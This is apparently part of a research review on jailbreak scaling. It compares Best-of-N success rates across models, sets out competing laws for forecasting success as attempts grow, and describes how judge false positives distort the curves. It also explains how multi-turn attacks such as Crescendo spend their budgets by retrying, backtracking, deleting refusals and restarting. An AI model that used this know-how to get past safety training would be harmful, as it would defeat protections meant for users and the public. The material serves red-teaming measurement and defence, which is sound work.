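The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes and colleagues, adds reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem before answering, to the models the attack can break. In the paper's online discussion, a reply apparently from one of the researchers gives a success rate of 69% for the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini.

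Feng and colleagues ran the text attack on the same 159 requests against GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the widest recent comparison, gave many attacks the same number of calls to the target model.

| Model | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 3,000 | 69% | *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, discussion |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,000 | 89% or 93%, depending on the judge | Feng and colleagues |
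| gpt-oss-20b | 100 | 92% | He and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 71% | He and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 33% | He and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 36% | He and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 12% | He and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 7% | He and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 2% | He and colleagues |

He and colleagues also repeated the attack on GPT-4o and reported a 54.5% success rate at 100 attempts. This was close to the original 49%, even though they used a different judge, a slightly different set of requests and a temperature of zero.

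Their figures for 20 and 100 attempts come from different benchmarks and judges, so they shouldn't be read as points on one curve. The results for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, show that this matters. Even if every request were equally hard, which gives the fastest possible growth, going from 20 to 100 independent attempts would raise a 33% success rate to 87%, below the 92% reported for gpt-oss-20b. Some of the difference between 33% and 92% must therefore come from the change of benchmark or judge, or from sampling error.

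The last three rows are weak evidence of progress in newer commercial models, because 20 attempts is a very small budget for this attack. Extending the 2024 curves back to 20 attempts, and undoing the effect of the shuffling, gives about 15% for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and 1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The newer figures of 12%, 7% and 2% are not much different. He and colleagues also used a temperature of zero and a strict judge, both of which tend to lower the score. Even so, GPT-5 may well be more resistant than GPT-4o.

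None of these replications covers thousands of attempts against a leading 2026 model. Biroli's longest runs reached 10,000 attempts, but on small open models and with the noise strength adjusted to each model, so they do not measure how robust the models are.

Other tests suggest that the newest models resist simple disguises well. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, fixed disguises succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts (0.04%) against Claude Fable 5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, meaning single techniques that succeed on more than 75% of the requests in some area of misuse. Random search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the lowest Best-of-N success rate of the models that He and colleagues tested, so a model can resist random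 variations of a plain request and still be easy to jailbreak in other ways.

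## Whether the curve is a power law, and what distorts it

A tester who has made 100 attempts per request and wants to predict the success rate at 10,000 has to guess how hard the remaining requests are. Extending a power law means assuming that the slope stays the same. Papers from 2026 disagree about whether it does. In some, the failure curve keeps its slope, in others it steepens as attempts accumulate, and in one it levels off. This affects how to read any experiment on safety training, because a slope that changes with the number of attempts or the choice of judge can easily look like an effect of the training.

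### Forecasting with the Beta law

Feng and colleagues tested the Beta law on twelve combinations of attack, target model and judge. For each combination they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, which gave them an accurate value for ASR@1000. They then drew 100 attempts per request from the full record, as if they had made no others, and produced a forecast in three steps:

1. Count the successes among the 100 attempts at each request.
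2. Find the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely.
3. Start from the measured failure rate at 100 attempts and extend it along the fitted slope, a:

failure at N attempts = failure at 100 attempts × (100/N)^a

With a slope of 0.37, for example, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts is 43% of the rate at 100.

These forecasts were off from the true ASR@1000 by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, was off by 12.04 points. Its estimates were too low in eleven of the twelve cases because, like the forecasts of Hughes and colleagues, it treats a request with no success so far as unbreakable. In three cases, Feng and colleagues also used 200 attempts per request to forecast how many an attacker would need for 95% success. They forecast 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

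A forecast can be good even if the Beta distribution isn't exactly right. In statistical tests, nine of the twelve combinations were consistent with the distribution, one was borderline and two were not. The poor fits tended to have more requests with a success rate near 0 or 1 than the distribution predicts.

The number of requests also limits accuracy. When the researchers used only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. In a simulation with a total of 10,000 attempts, the slope estimate was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. The slope describes how requests differ, so beyond a certain point a tester learns more about it from new requests than from more attempts at the old ones.

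The remaining errors lean in one direction. The forecast success rate was too low in nine of the twelve cases and too high in two, a bias that Feng and colleagues acknowledge but do not explain. A slope that increases with the budget would produce it. Their measured success rates at 200 and 1,000 attempts against GPT-4.1-mini make it possible to check. (Jailbreak-R1 is a model trained to rewrite harmful prompts.)

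| Attack | Judge | Fitted slope | Measured slope, 200 to 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | HarmBench classifier | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Random text changes | HarmBench classifier | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | HarmBench classifier | 0.99 | 2.3 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The measured slope is steeper in every row. The 2.3 is weak evidence because the failure rate had fallen to 1.2% by 200 attempts, equivalent to two requests out of 159. The other rows all use the same requests, so they are not independent confirmations, but they suggest that the curve bends.

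### An attack that leaves no request safe

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a formula with a bend built in:

failure after N attempts ≈ C × N^(−v) × e^(−μN)

The middle factor is a power law with slope v. The last factor shrinks by the same proportion with every additional attempt, so it eventually dominates if μ is above zero.

The derivation works with the probability that a reply is safe, which is 1 − p. Let s be the highest value that this probability approaches for any request. The "upper-edge" assumption is that the share of requests within a small fraction ε of s is proportional to ε^v. The formula then follows:

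1. The failure rate is the average, over requests, of the safe probability raised to the power N.
2. Dividing every safe probability by s takes a factor of s^N out of the average.
3. The rescaled probabilities reach all the way up to 1, as they do in the Beta law, so their average falls as N^(−v).
4. Writing s as e^(−μ) turns s^N into e^(−μN).

The curve is a plain power law only when s equals 1, which makes μ zero and means that some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. If s is 0.99, even the hardest request succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average, and the exponential factor falls to 37% at 100 attempts and 0.004% at 1,000.

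Halder and colleagues found that the failure rate fell roughly as a power law when they repeatedly sampled small open models' replies to plain requests, and faster when they first added text from an automated attack such as GCG. (They call this prompt injection, although the added text sits in the attacker's own prompt.) Under attack, the curve stayed nearly straight for a larger commercial model, which they label GPT-Turbo-4.5, but bent clearly for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their explanation is that a strong attack on a weak model raises p for every request, including the hardest, whereas with a stronger model p stays close to zero for some requests.

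They also built a toy model of why this might happen. In it, replies are strings of two-valued tokens that collect in the valleys of a random landscape, and the largest valleys count as unsafe. An attack tilts the landscape towards those valleys. With a slight tilt, some prompts still lead almost entirely to safe replies, but with a strong tilt, every prompt leads to unsafe replies some of the time. This makes the mechanism plausible, but the model is much simpler than a language model, and the evidence for the formula is mostly the fitted curves.

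### Success against computing effort

A third curve has a ceiling. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, measured the attacker's budget in floating-point operations and fitted a saturating exponential to four kinds of attack. In its simplest form, with C for the computation spent, such a curve is:

success = ceiling × (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

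The gap between the success rate and its ceiling shrinks by the same factor each time the attacker adds a fixed amount of computation, whereas under a power law the attacker has to multiply the budget by a fixed factor to get the same proportional drop in the failure rate.

A small experiment may not distinguish the two curves. Suppose every attempt takes the same effort and the true curve follows from the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution used earlier, which gives 41% success at 10 attempts and 74% at 100. A saturating exponential with a ceiling of 74% can pass through both points. At 10,000 attempts the exponential still gives 74%, while the Beta curve has reached 96%. A defender who relied on the exponential would conclude that about a quarter of the requests would never succeed.

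However, the result is not a direct test of the Beta law, because only one of the four kinds of attack selects from repeated samples. The other three search or refine, so later steps build on earlier ones and the attempts are not independent.

Changing the horizontal axis can also change the slope, even if the model and attack stay the same. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plot success against the average computation used per request, and an attack stops working on a request once it succeeds. Easy requests drop out early, so average computation grows more slowly than the permitted number of attempts, N. If failure falls as N^(−a), with a below 1, the average number of attempts made grows as N^(1−a). The slope of failure against average computation is therefore a/(1 − a). For example, a slope of 0.4 against permitted attempts becomes 0.67 against average computation.

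The choice of axis can also change which attack looks better. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks for up to ten steps each against a version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. An attack that used a second model to rewrite prompts succeeded on 75% of requests, and one that used stock templates succeeded on 67%. But the template attack reached 50% success with about half the computation the rewriting attack needed. The third attack, GCG, needed roughly thirteen times as much computation as the template attack to reach 50%.

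### Separating the request, the variation and the reply

Biroli builds his curve from separate contributions by the request, the random variation of the prompt and the random reply. His model gives the probability that one reply to one variation is harmful:

p = e^(−α − η/T), capped at 1

Here α is a barrier specific to the request, η is an additional barrier specific to the variation, and T is the temperature. The terms come from physics, where a particle needs enough random heat energy to cross an energy barrier, and escape becomes exponentially rarer as the barrier gets higher. Across requests, α follows a normal distribution. For any one request, η follows an exponential distribution, whose typical size also differs between requests. Five numbers describe the whole population: the mean and spread of α, the mean and spread of the quantity that sets the size of η (on a logarithmic scale),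 and the correlation between α and that quantity.

Some evidence suggests that the two barriers reflect how the model actually responds, beyond being a convenient way to fit the data. Biroli trained a simple linear predictor on a model's internal state after it had read a prompt but before it replied. The predictor explained 69% of the differences in success between variations of the same request, so a variation's chances are largely settled before the reply begins. Temperature also affects success as the formula predicts. With the barriers fitted at temperature 1, the formula predicted success at four other temperatures with at most about a quarter of the error of a version in which temperature acted on both barriers.

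When an attacker draws one reply per variation, each attempt uses a new variation and a new reply, so only the request's average success rate matters. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of that rate is roughly normally distributed across requests. His law therefore differs from the Beta law for requests with a rate below 1/N, which make up most of those still unbroken after N attempts. The Beta law gives these requests a power-law tail, whereas Biroli's model gives them a thinner tail that falls off increasingly fast toward lower rates.

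In the following invented example, the typical request has a success rate of 1%, and the natural logarithm of the rate has a standard deviation of 2.

| Attempts (N) | Requests with a success rate below 1/N | Reduction from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | |
| 1,000 | 12% | 4-fold |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 12-fold |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 39-fold |

Under a power law, the reduction would be the same in every row. Here the slope keeps rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N, but more slowly when requests vary more in difficulty.

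### From 100 variations to 10,000

To test this, Biroli used 400 harmful requests and two open Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. He fitted the laws to data from 100 variations of each request, then compared their forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 variations. Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier, and the much stricter HarmBench classifier each labelled the replies. The table gives the typical factor by which each law's forecast of the failure rate was wrong, where a factor of 1 means a perfect forecast.

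| Model | Judge | Biroli's law | Beta law | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

On the 7B model, the measured slope rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000 by Granite's labels, and from 0.13 to 0.65 over the same range by HarmBench's. Some rise is compatible with the Beta law, whose slope also starts low before it settles. The better evidence against the Beta law is that its forecasts were worse even though it allows for this early rise.

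A law with five adjustable parameters has an advantage in fitting data over a law with two. Biroli partly addresses this by fitting the laws to a random half of the requests and forecasting the other half. With HarmBench's labels, or with labels that required both judges to agree, his law's forecasts were off by an average factor of at most 1.2, and the Beta law's by 1.3 to 1.6.

The phrase "from 100 to 10,000" can mislead, because Biroli drew 300 replies to each of the 100 variations. He therefore fitted his law to 30,000 replies per request, three times as many as in the run it was forecasting. This is a fair test of the curve's shape, but it requires far more replies than the forecast by Feng and colleagues, which used 100 per request. The 10,000-variation runs also used random noise inside the model, not changes to the text.

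The good results for the Beta law in one paper and the poor ones in the other are less contradictory than they look. In the worst of their twelve cases, Feng and colleagues forecast 82.5% success when the true rate was 88.6%, an error of about six percentage points. But the forecast failure rate was 17.5% and the true one 11.4%, an error of a factor of 1.5, about the same as in Biroli's table. Near 100% success, an error of a few points can be a large relative error in the failure rate. The Beta law seems good enough to estimate roughly how often an attack will succeed with ten times the budget. It is less reliable for estimating the small share of requests that still fail at a hundred times the budget, where it probably makes the model look safer than it is.

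### When the benchmark runs out of hard requests

Biroli also offers a different explanation for the exponential fall that Halder and colleagues describe. Suppose the hardest request on a 400-request benchmark has probability p of succeeding on each attempt. Once the number of attempts is well past 1/p, nearly all the other requests have succeeded, and the rest of the average curve is that single request's exponential. This will happen on any finite benchmark unless some of its requests are impossible. The Llama model that broke the power law in the original Best-of-N data fits this explanation, since every request succeeded within the budget.

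He checked the idea by recomputing the curve for random subsets of his requests. Small subsets turned exponential early, and larger ones followed the population's curve for longer. If a real minimum shared by all requests caused the exponential, the turning point should have stopped moving once the subsets were large enough to include requests near that minimum. It kept moving as the subsets grew, up to the full set of 400 requests.

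Halder and colleagues could still be right, because random noise is a weaker attack than a string found by GCG, and a strong enough attack may well raise p above zero for every request. But their comparison between attacked and unattacked models cannot show which explanation is correct. A stronger attack also raises p for the hardest request in the benchmark, so every request is jailbroken sooner, and both explanations predict that the curve will bend earlier. Repeating the experiment with larger and larger benchmarks would distinguish them.

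A measured slope means little once only a few requests are left. For the 7B model, Biroli trusted the slope only where no single request contributed more than half of the remaining failure rate, which held up to 5,000 attempts.

### False alarms accumulate

False alarms in long runs, which Hughes and colleagues guarded against by reading every flagged reply, also distort the shape of the curve. If a judge wrongly flags a fixed share f of harmless replies, a model that never complies will still have a measured success rate of 1 − (1 − f)^N after N attempts.

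| False-positive rate | 10 attempts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Even a very accurate judge, which mislabels 0.1% of harmless replies as harmful, will make a perfectly safe model appear jailbroken on 63% of requests if each request is attempted 1,000 times.

For a model with real weaknesses, a request stays in the "failed" column only if the attack never works and the judge never raises a false alarm. The two probabilities multiply:

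measured failure = true failure × (1 − f)^N ≈ true failure × e^(−fN)

If true failure follows a power law, this is Halder and colleagues' formula with the judge's false-positive rate in place of μ. An exponential bend can therefore come from a strong attack, a small benchmark or a judge that gives false positives, and the curve alone is not enough to tell which.

Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% adds 0.39 to the measured slope, whatever the true slope is. A true slope of 0.4 would appear as 0.79 and one of 0.2 as 0.59, so training that halved the true slope would seem to have reduced it by only a quarter. Even a rate of about 0.03% would be enough to explain why the slopes that Feng and colleagues measured for random text changes exceeded the fitted ones, so the judges' false positives may account for part of that bend.

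For measuring slope, a judge that is too strict is better than one that is too lenient. If a judge misses half of the harmful replies at random, the effect is the same as halving every p, which leaves the slope at large budgets unchanged.

### What a human reader found

Biroli checked his two judges with a blind audit of 500 replies from the 3B model's long run. He counted a reply as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in part or in garbled form, and set aside 37 he was unsure about. After weighting the sample to match the whole run, he estimated that 14% of the replies flagged by Granite were harmful (confidence interval 9% to 23%), compared with 79% of those flagged by HarmBench (70% to 86%). Of the replies flagged by both judges, 88% were harmful.

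Even the better judge, HarmBench, makes too many errors to be used unchecked over thousands of attempts. It flagged 0.3% of all replies, and about a fifth of those flags were wrong, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.06%. If the errors were spread evenly, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on about 45% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each.

In practice, the judge's errors are not spread evenly across requests. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 audited replies that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. These requests determine where the curve turns exponential. On the 3B model, it turned at about 110 attempts under Granite's labels, while the law fitted to HarmBench's labels puts the turning point at about 20,000. Granite's errors mostly explain the early turn. They also weaken the test with random subsets, which used Granite's labels.

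False alarms can also depend on the input. In a follow-up experiment on 30 requests, about 1% of the noisy variations pushed the model into an abnormal internal state. Granite flagged 65% of the replies produced in that state, and HarmBench flagged 0.4%. Subtracting one overall false-positive rate from the results would not correct for errors like these.

Both judges also missed 3 harmful replies among the 96 unflagged replies that were audited. That count is small, but replies that neither judge flagged made up 95% of the run. If the proportion is even roughly right, the judges missed several times as many harmful replies as they caught together.

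### Which findings about slope hold up

In Biroli's comparison of two models, the choice of judge changed which one looked safer. With Granite, the typical request succeeded on 4.6% of attempts against the 3B model and 1.2% against the 7B model. With HarmBench, the figures were 0.15% and 0.23%. The spread in difficulty between requests differed more consistently, and was wider for the 7B model both when Granite judged alone and when both judges had to agree. A wider spread means a flatter curve at large budgets, so in this one comparison the 7B model had the flatter eventual curve under both of those judging rules.

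The slope still depends heavily on the attack, so slopes from different papers are rarely comparable. On the 3B model, with the same judge and requests, doubling the strength of the noise cut the spread in difficulty (the standard deviation of the log success rate) from 1.60 to 0.54. Random text changes gave a spread of 1.25.

The finding that attacks can change rank as the number of attempts grows is more reliable. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes overtook ADV-LLM by the fifteenth attempt. At 1,000 attempts they lead by 93% to 75% according to the HarmBench classifier, and by 89% to 72% according to the other judge. If a judge's false-positive rate is the same for both attacks, it multiplies both failure rates by the same factor, so it cannot change which attack leads.

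The same reasoning helps with comparisons before and after training. If the judge raises false alarms equally often for both versions of a model, the error cancels when one failure rate is divided by the other at the same number of attempts, or when one slope is subtracted from the other. In the example above, the true slopes of 0.4 and 0.2 differ by 0.20, and so do the distorted slopes of 0.79 and 0.59. But the ratio of the slopes falls from 2 to about 1.3, so "training halved the slope" is a much less reliable claim than "training lowered the slope by 0.2".

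Even the subtraction fails if training changes how often the judge flags safe replies as harmful, which it may well do. A model trained to answer attacks with long, helpful-sounding safe replies gives the judge more text to misread than a model that refuses in one sentence. Checking this would require reading a sample of flagged replies from the model before and after training.

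## How retries, backtracking and restarts spend a budget

The formulas so far treat a whole conversation as one attempt with a single chance of success. In a multi-turn attack, that chance depends partly on what the attacker does after a refusal. An attacker with ten calls to a model (one call is one message and its reply) could start several conversations and abandon each at the first refusal, or stay in one conversation and reword every refused message. Rewording can succeed far more often, and it also changes how much protection a given amount of safety training seems to provide.

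### The control loop

In each cycle of an automated multi-turn attack, an attacking model writes a message, the target model replies, and a judge scores the reply. The program then advances to the next step, retries, backtracks or restarts, until the judge scores a reply as a success or the budget runs out.

Every action except stopping leads to another call, but the actions differ in how much earlier work they keep. Backtracking discards only the refused exchange. Restarting also discards every step the model had already accepted, so the attacker has to use more calls to repeat those steps.

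The judge's verdict determines the next step of the attack as well as measuring its success, so a poor judge can weaken the attack itself. If the judge labels a refusal as an answer, the attack continues with the refusal still in the conversation. If it labels an answer as a refusal, the program deletes a useful reply.

### How Crescendo handles a refusal

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) introduced Crescendo, the best-known attack of this kind. The attack opens with a harmless question related to the goal and escalates in small steps, each building on the model's previous reply. The researchers first ran it by hand, then automated it with GPT-4 as both the attacker and the judges.

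In the automated version, a "refusal judge" checks whether the target model declined or a content filter intervened. If either happened, the program deletes the question from the conversation the target sees and writes a new one. The attacking model keeps a record of the deleted question, marked as refused or filtered, so it can learn from the failure. This memory seems to matter a great deal. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the gains of a similar attack to remembering the rejected turns.

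If the reply is not a refusal, another judge rates how fully it completes the task. A further judge then checks that verdict, because GPT-4 sometimes acknowledged that a task was complete but did not mark it as a success. An accepted message therefore takes four supporting calls to GPT-4, and a budget that counts only target replies omits them.

The standard settings allow ten rounds and ten backtracks per conversation, and ten separate conversations per task. In the published pseudocode, a refused question also uses up a round, so the attack makes at most ten calls to the target per conversation and 100 per task. Each new conversation is a restart. Against GPT-4, 56% of conversations succeeded on average, but with ten conversations per task the attack succeeded at least once on 98% of the 50 tasks.

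Other versions of Crescendo count differently, so an attack's name alone is not enough to identify its budget. The larger-budget version that Zhang and colleagues tested allows ten retries at every turn, within a total of 50 interactions. *Crescendo Attack (Multi-Turn)*, Microsoft's guide to the version in its security-testing tool, gives an example with separate limits of seven turns and four backtracks.

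### Restarting under a new plan

When Crescendo restarts, it uses the same general instructions and relies on chance to produce a different conversation. ActorBreaker and X-Teaming restart with a different plan. ActorBreaker builds each plan around a different "actor" connected with the harmful goal, while X-Teaming writes a set of strategies, each with its own persona, context and outline of the turns. Both attacks reword messages within a conversation and, if the last turn fails, start again with the next actor or strategy. In their larger-budget tests, Zhang and colleagues allowed ActorBreaker five actors and X-Teaming ten strategies.

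The attacks also differ in what counts as progress:

| Attack | Advances when | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | the reply is not a refusal | deletes the exchange and rewords |
| ActorBreaker | the reply is not a refusal | rewords |
| X-Teaming | the reply scores higher than any so far | rewords |
| Chain of Attack | the reply is closer to the goal than both the previous reply and one given without the history | backtracks if it is further away than both, or else retries |

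A stricter rule for advancing spends more of the budget on steps that the model has already answered.

Rerunning the same plan can work about as well as switching to a new one, because chance variation makes each run different, though a new plan should help most when the old one caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues gave Crescendo's and X-Teaming's message writers the same rules for retrying and ran each method up to 15 times per request. Crescendo, which uses one fixed plan, reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more slowly and ended at a similar level. Its different strategies produced more varied opening messages than Crescendo's, but averaged over all turns, the two methods' messages were about equally varied. The researchers suggest that the conversations may converge as they approach the same harmful goal.

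### What a refusal left in the history does

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation it receives, so an earlier refusal may make another more likely. Several experiments support this, though none measures the effect directly in a complete attack.

Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, ran five-turn attacks on six models in seven languages and never deleted a refusal from the conversation. The attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations. In the 29% of conversations where the model's first reply was a refusal, the success rate was only 6.6%, which implies a rate of about 74% for the rest. The researchers attribute the low figure to the refusal staying in the conversation. But requests that a model refuses immediately are probably harder, and conversations that succeeded on the first turn all fall in the other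 group. The comparison therefore can't show how much deleting refusals would have changed the success rate.

Russinovich and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Crescendo against GPT-4 on the same 15 tasks with a limit of zero, five or ten backtracks. One political misinformation task succeeded in every run even without backtracking, while an extremist manifesto was hard to obtain without it. Doubling the number of rounds made up for only part of the difference. According to the pseudocode, an attack with no backtracks left keeps the refusal in the conversation and continues, so all three settings allow ten calls. If the program follows the pseudocode, backtracking helped by removing refusals from the conversation, not by allowing extra calls.

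Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran a more carefully controlled test, using requests that were not harmful. The 60 questions each asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Jordan asked each of nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google every question ten times on its own, and ten times after a more extreme question on an unrelated topic that the models usually refused to answer.

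The earlier refusal lowered compliance by 12 to 31 percentage points on five of the models and made no clear difference on two. It raised compliance on the other two, from 27% to 44% for Claude Opus 5 and from 6% to 16% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models differed more when the refused question was a more extreme version of the one that followed, with compliance rising from 29% to 66% on Opus 5 but falling from 25% to 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

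Jordan also tested borderline prompts from public benchmarks, using only those that each model refused some of the time. An earlier, unrelated refusal lowered compliance by 5 to 28 points on all five models with at least 20 such prompts, including Opus 5. Jordan ran each prompt only once per condition, so the individual figures are rough. The earlier question also changed the subject, and the experiment could not separate the effect of that change from that of the refusal.

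On most models, a refusal probably makes the next refusal more likely, but the size and sometimes the direction of the effect depend on the model and the request. None of these experiments measured the effect directly by replaying the same harmful conversation with and without the refusal.

### A toy model of retries and restarts

In a hypothetical example, an attack needs five steps in order, and the model accepts each message with probability 0.5, regardless of what happened before. An attacker who gives up at the first refusal succeeds with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%.

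Now suppose the attacker can retry each step up to three times, deleting every refusal so that it has no effect on later messages. The calculation has three parts:

1. Each step allows four tries, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%.
2. All five steps succeed with probability 0.9375^5, or 72%.
3. The attacker reaches 4.4 steps on average and makes just under two calls at each, for an average total of 8.3 calls.

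An attacker who only restarts can start about four conversations with the same 8.3 calls, because most end within a call or two. Each conversation has a 3% chance of success, so the total chance is about 13%. Reaching 72% by restarting alone would take 45 calls on average.

Next, suppose safety training halves the chance of acceptance at every step, from 0.5 to 0.25. The table shows how much this helps against four kinds of attacker. The third row follows the Crescendo pseudocode, in which all steps share a limit of ten calls.

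| Attacker's rule | Success before training | Success after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, no retries | 3% | 0.1% | 32-fold |
| Restarts only, with the same average number of calls as the last row | 13% | 0.5% | 25-fold |
| One conversation, ten calls in total | 62% | 8% | 8-fold |
| One conversation, up to three retries per step | 72% | 15% | 5-fold |

If an attacker has to get past five steps with one try at each, halving the success rate per try from 50% to 25% cuts the chance of getting past all five by a factor of 2^5, or 32. With four tries per step, the same halving lowers the chance of getting past each step only from 94% to 68%, a factor of 1.37, so the chance of getting past all five falls by a factor of 1.37^5, or about 5.

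The contrast is greater still when the attacker has no limit on calls. Retrying each step until it works takes 10 calls on average before training and 20 after, while restarting after every refusal takes 62 before and about 1,360 after.

A developer who tests this model without retries would therefore find that the training cuts the per-attempt success rate 32-fold, but the reduction would be only fivefold against an attacker who backtracks. As before, a whole conversation counts as one attempt.

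Retries seem to offset real defences in a similar way. In *Crescendo* (2025), a later article about the attack, Russinovich and Salem describe two defences that add an ethical reminder to each message. Both lowered the attack's success on some tasks, but it still often worked, especially with more turns or backtracks.

The toy model also shows how much an attacker could gain by deleting refusals. If every refusal stayed in the conversation and halved the chance of acceptance for all later messages, an attacker with three retries per step would succeed only 6% of the time instead of 72%. This assumption is deliberately strong, and the mixed results from Jordan's experiment suggest it would be wrong for some models.

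### Where the toy model is too simple

**Retries are correlated.** The coin-toss model gives every retry the same 50% chance of acceptance, but a refusal is evidence that the step is hard. Suppose instead that each step has its own fixed chance of acceptance, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The average is still 50%, and an attacker without retries still completes all five steps 3% of the time. But an attacker with four tries per step now gets past each step 80% of the time instead of 94%, and completes all five 33% of the time instead of 72%.

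Measurements suggest that the results of identical retries are strongly correlated. Jordan took benchmark prompts that were supposed to be harmless but that a model had refused once, and sent each one four more times in new conversations. Only 2% to 15% of the prompts, depending on the model, got a mix of refusals and other replies, or 22% to 35% if replies on which the judges disagreed are counted as non-refusals. If each reply had been an independent coin flip, about 88% would have. Larsen's repeated runs showed a similar pattern, with most prompts getting the same label every time.

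Attackers usually reword a message before retrying, which should weaken the correlation. In the Best-of-N experiments, varied prompts succeeded much more often than repeats of the same prompt. Wording can also make a large difference within a conversation. In a three-message attempt to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word, Russinovich and colleagues estimated a 99.9% chance that the model would accept the last message when it referred back to the model's previous reply. The chance fell below 1% when the message named the word indirectly instead.

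**Steps depend on each other.** In the same example, the model accepted the second message 36% of the time when it was sent alone and 99.99% of the time when it followed the first. Without the first message, acceptance of the third fell from 99.9% to 17%. These figures are estimates based on how likely the reply was to open with a word of agreement. A conversation that has gone well is therefore worth keeping, and a restart that goes worse early may also lower the chances of success at every later step.

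**Steps differ in difficulty.** The early messages of an attack may be harmless questions that almost any model would answer, with most of the difficulty at the end. Suppose the first four steps each have a 90% chance of acceptance and the last has 4.8%. An attacker without retries still succeeds 3% of the time. With three retries per step, the attacker makes about the same number of calls as before but now succeeds only 18% of the time, because four tries at the last step usually fail.

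This also changes the apparent effect of training. If training halves acceptance only at the last step, success falls twofold without retries and almost twofold with them. The large gap between a 32-fold and a fivefold reduction appears only if training makes the model more reluctant at every step. A developer may not want that, because the model would then refuse many harmless questions.

**Some interfaces do not allow editing.** In their manual tests, Russinovich and colleagues used the editing features of ChatGPT and Gemini to replace refused messages, and started a new conversation on services without such a feature. An attacker on those services can still retry with the refusal in place, but cannot remove it without losing the earlier steps. Russinovich and Salem note that Crescendo is not effective on a system that keeps no conversation history, since there are no earlier turns to build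 on.

**Some refusals come from a separate classifier, not the model.** Of the 7,664 benchmark prompts that Jordan sent to Claude Opus 5, the classifier blocked 794 and the model refused 790. Jordan argues that only the model's refusals can depend on the conversation. If that is right, a cleaner history would help an attacker only against the model's refusals, and getting past the classifier would require rewording the prompt.

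### What the defender can still see

Backtracking hides a refusal from the model and from a safety filter that reads only the current version of the conversation. But the service handled every call, including the refused ones, and can log them.

In such a record, backtracking would appear as several calls that begin with the same conversation and end with different messages. Restarts are harder to connect because they share no history. The service would have to link them by account or subject, which requires monitoring across conversations. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no service keeps a record.

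Edits in a chat window can also leave visible traces. The ChatGPT screenshots that Russinovich and colleagues published show counters such as "3/3" beside some messages, which suggests the service had stored earlier versions.

Researchers who run these attacks can keep the same information. Microsoft's tool has an option to print the abandoned branches along with the final conversation.

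## How much multi-turn attacks owe to their budgets

A multi-turn attack may succeed because the earlier messages change how the model responds to the last one, or because the attacker has many chances to find a message that works. A success rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. One way to start separating them is to reduce an attack's budget without changing its method.

### Five attacks at two budgets

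In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues did this with five attacks: Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, X-Teaming and Foot-in-the-Door (FITD). FITD starts from a harmless version of the request and moves towards the real one in small steps. The same model, Qwen2.5 32B, wrote the messages for all five. Each attack tried 159 HarmBench requests against four target models, in conversations of up to five turns.

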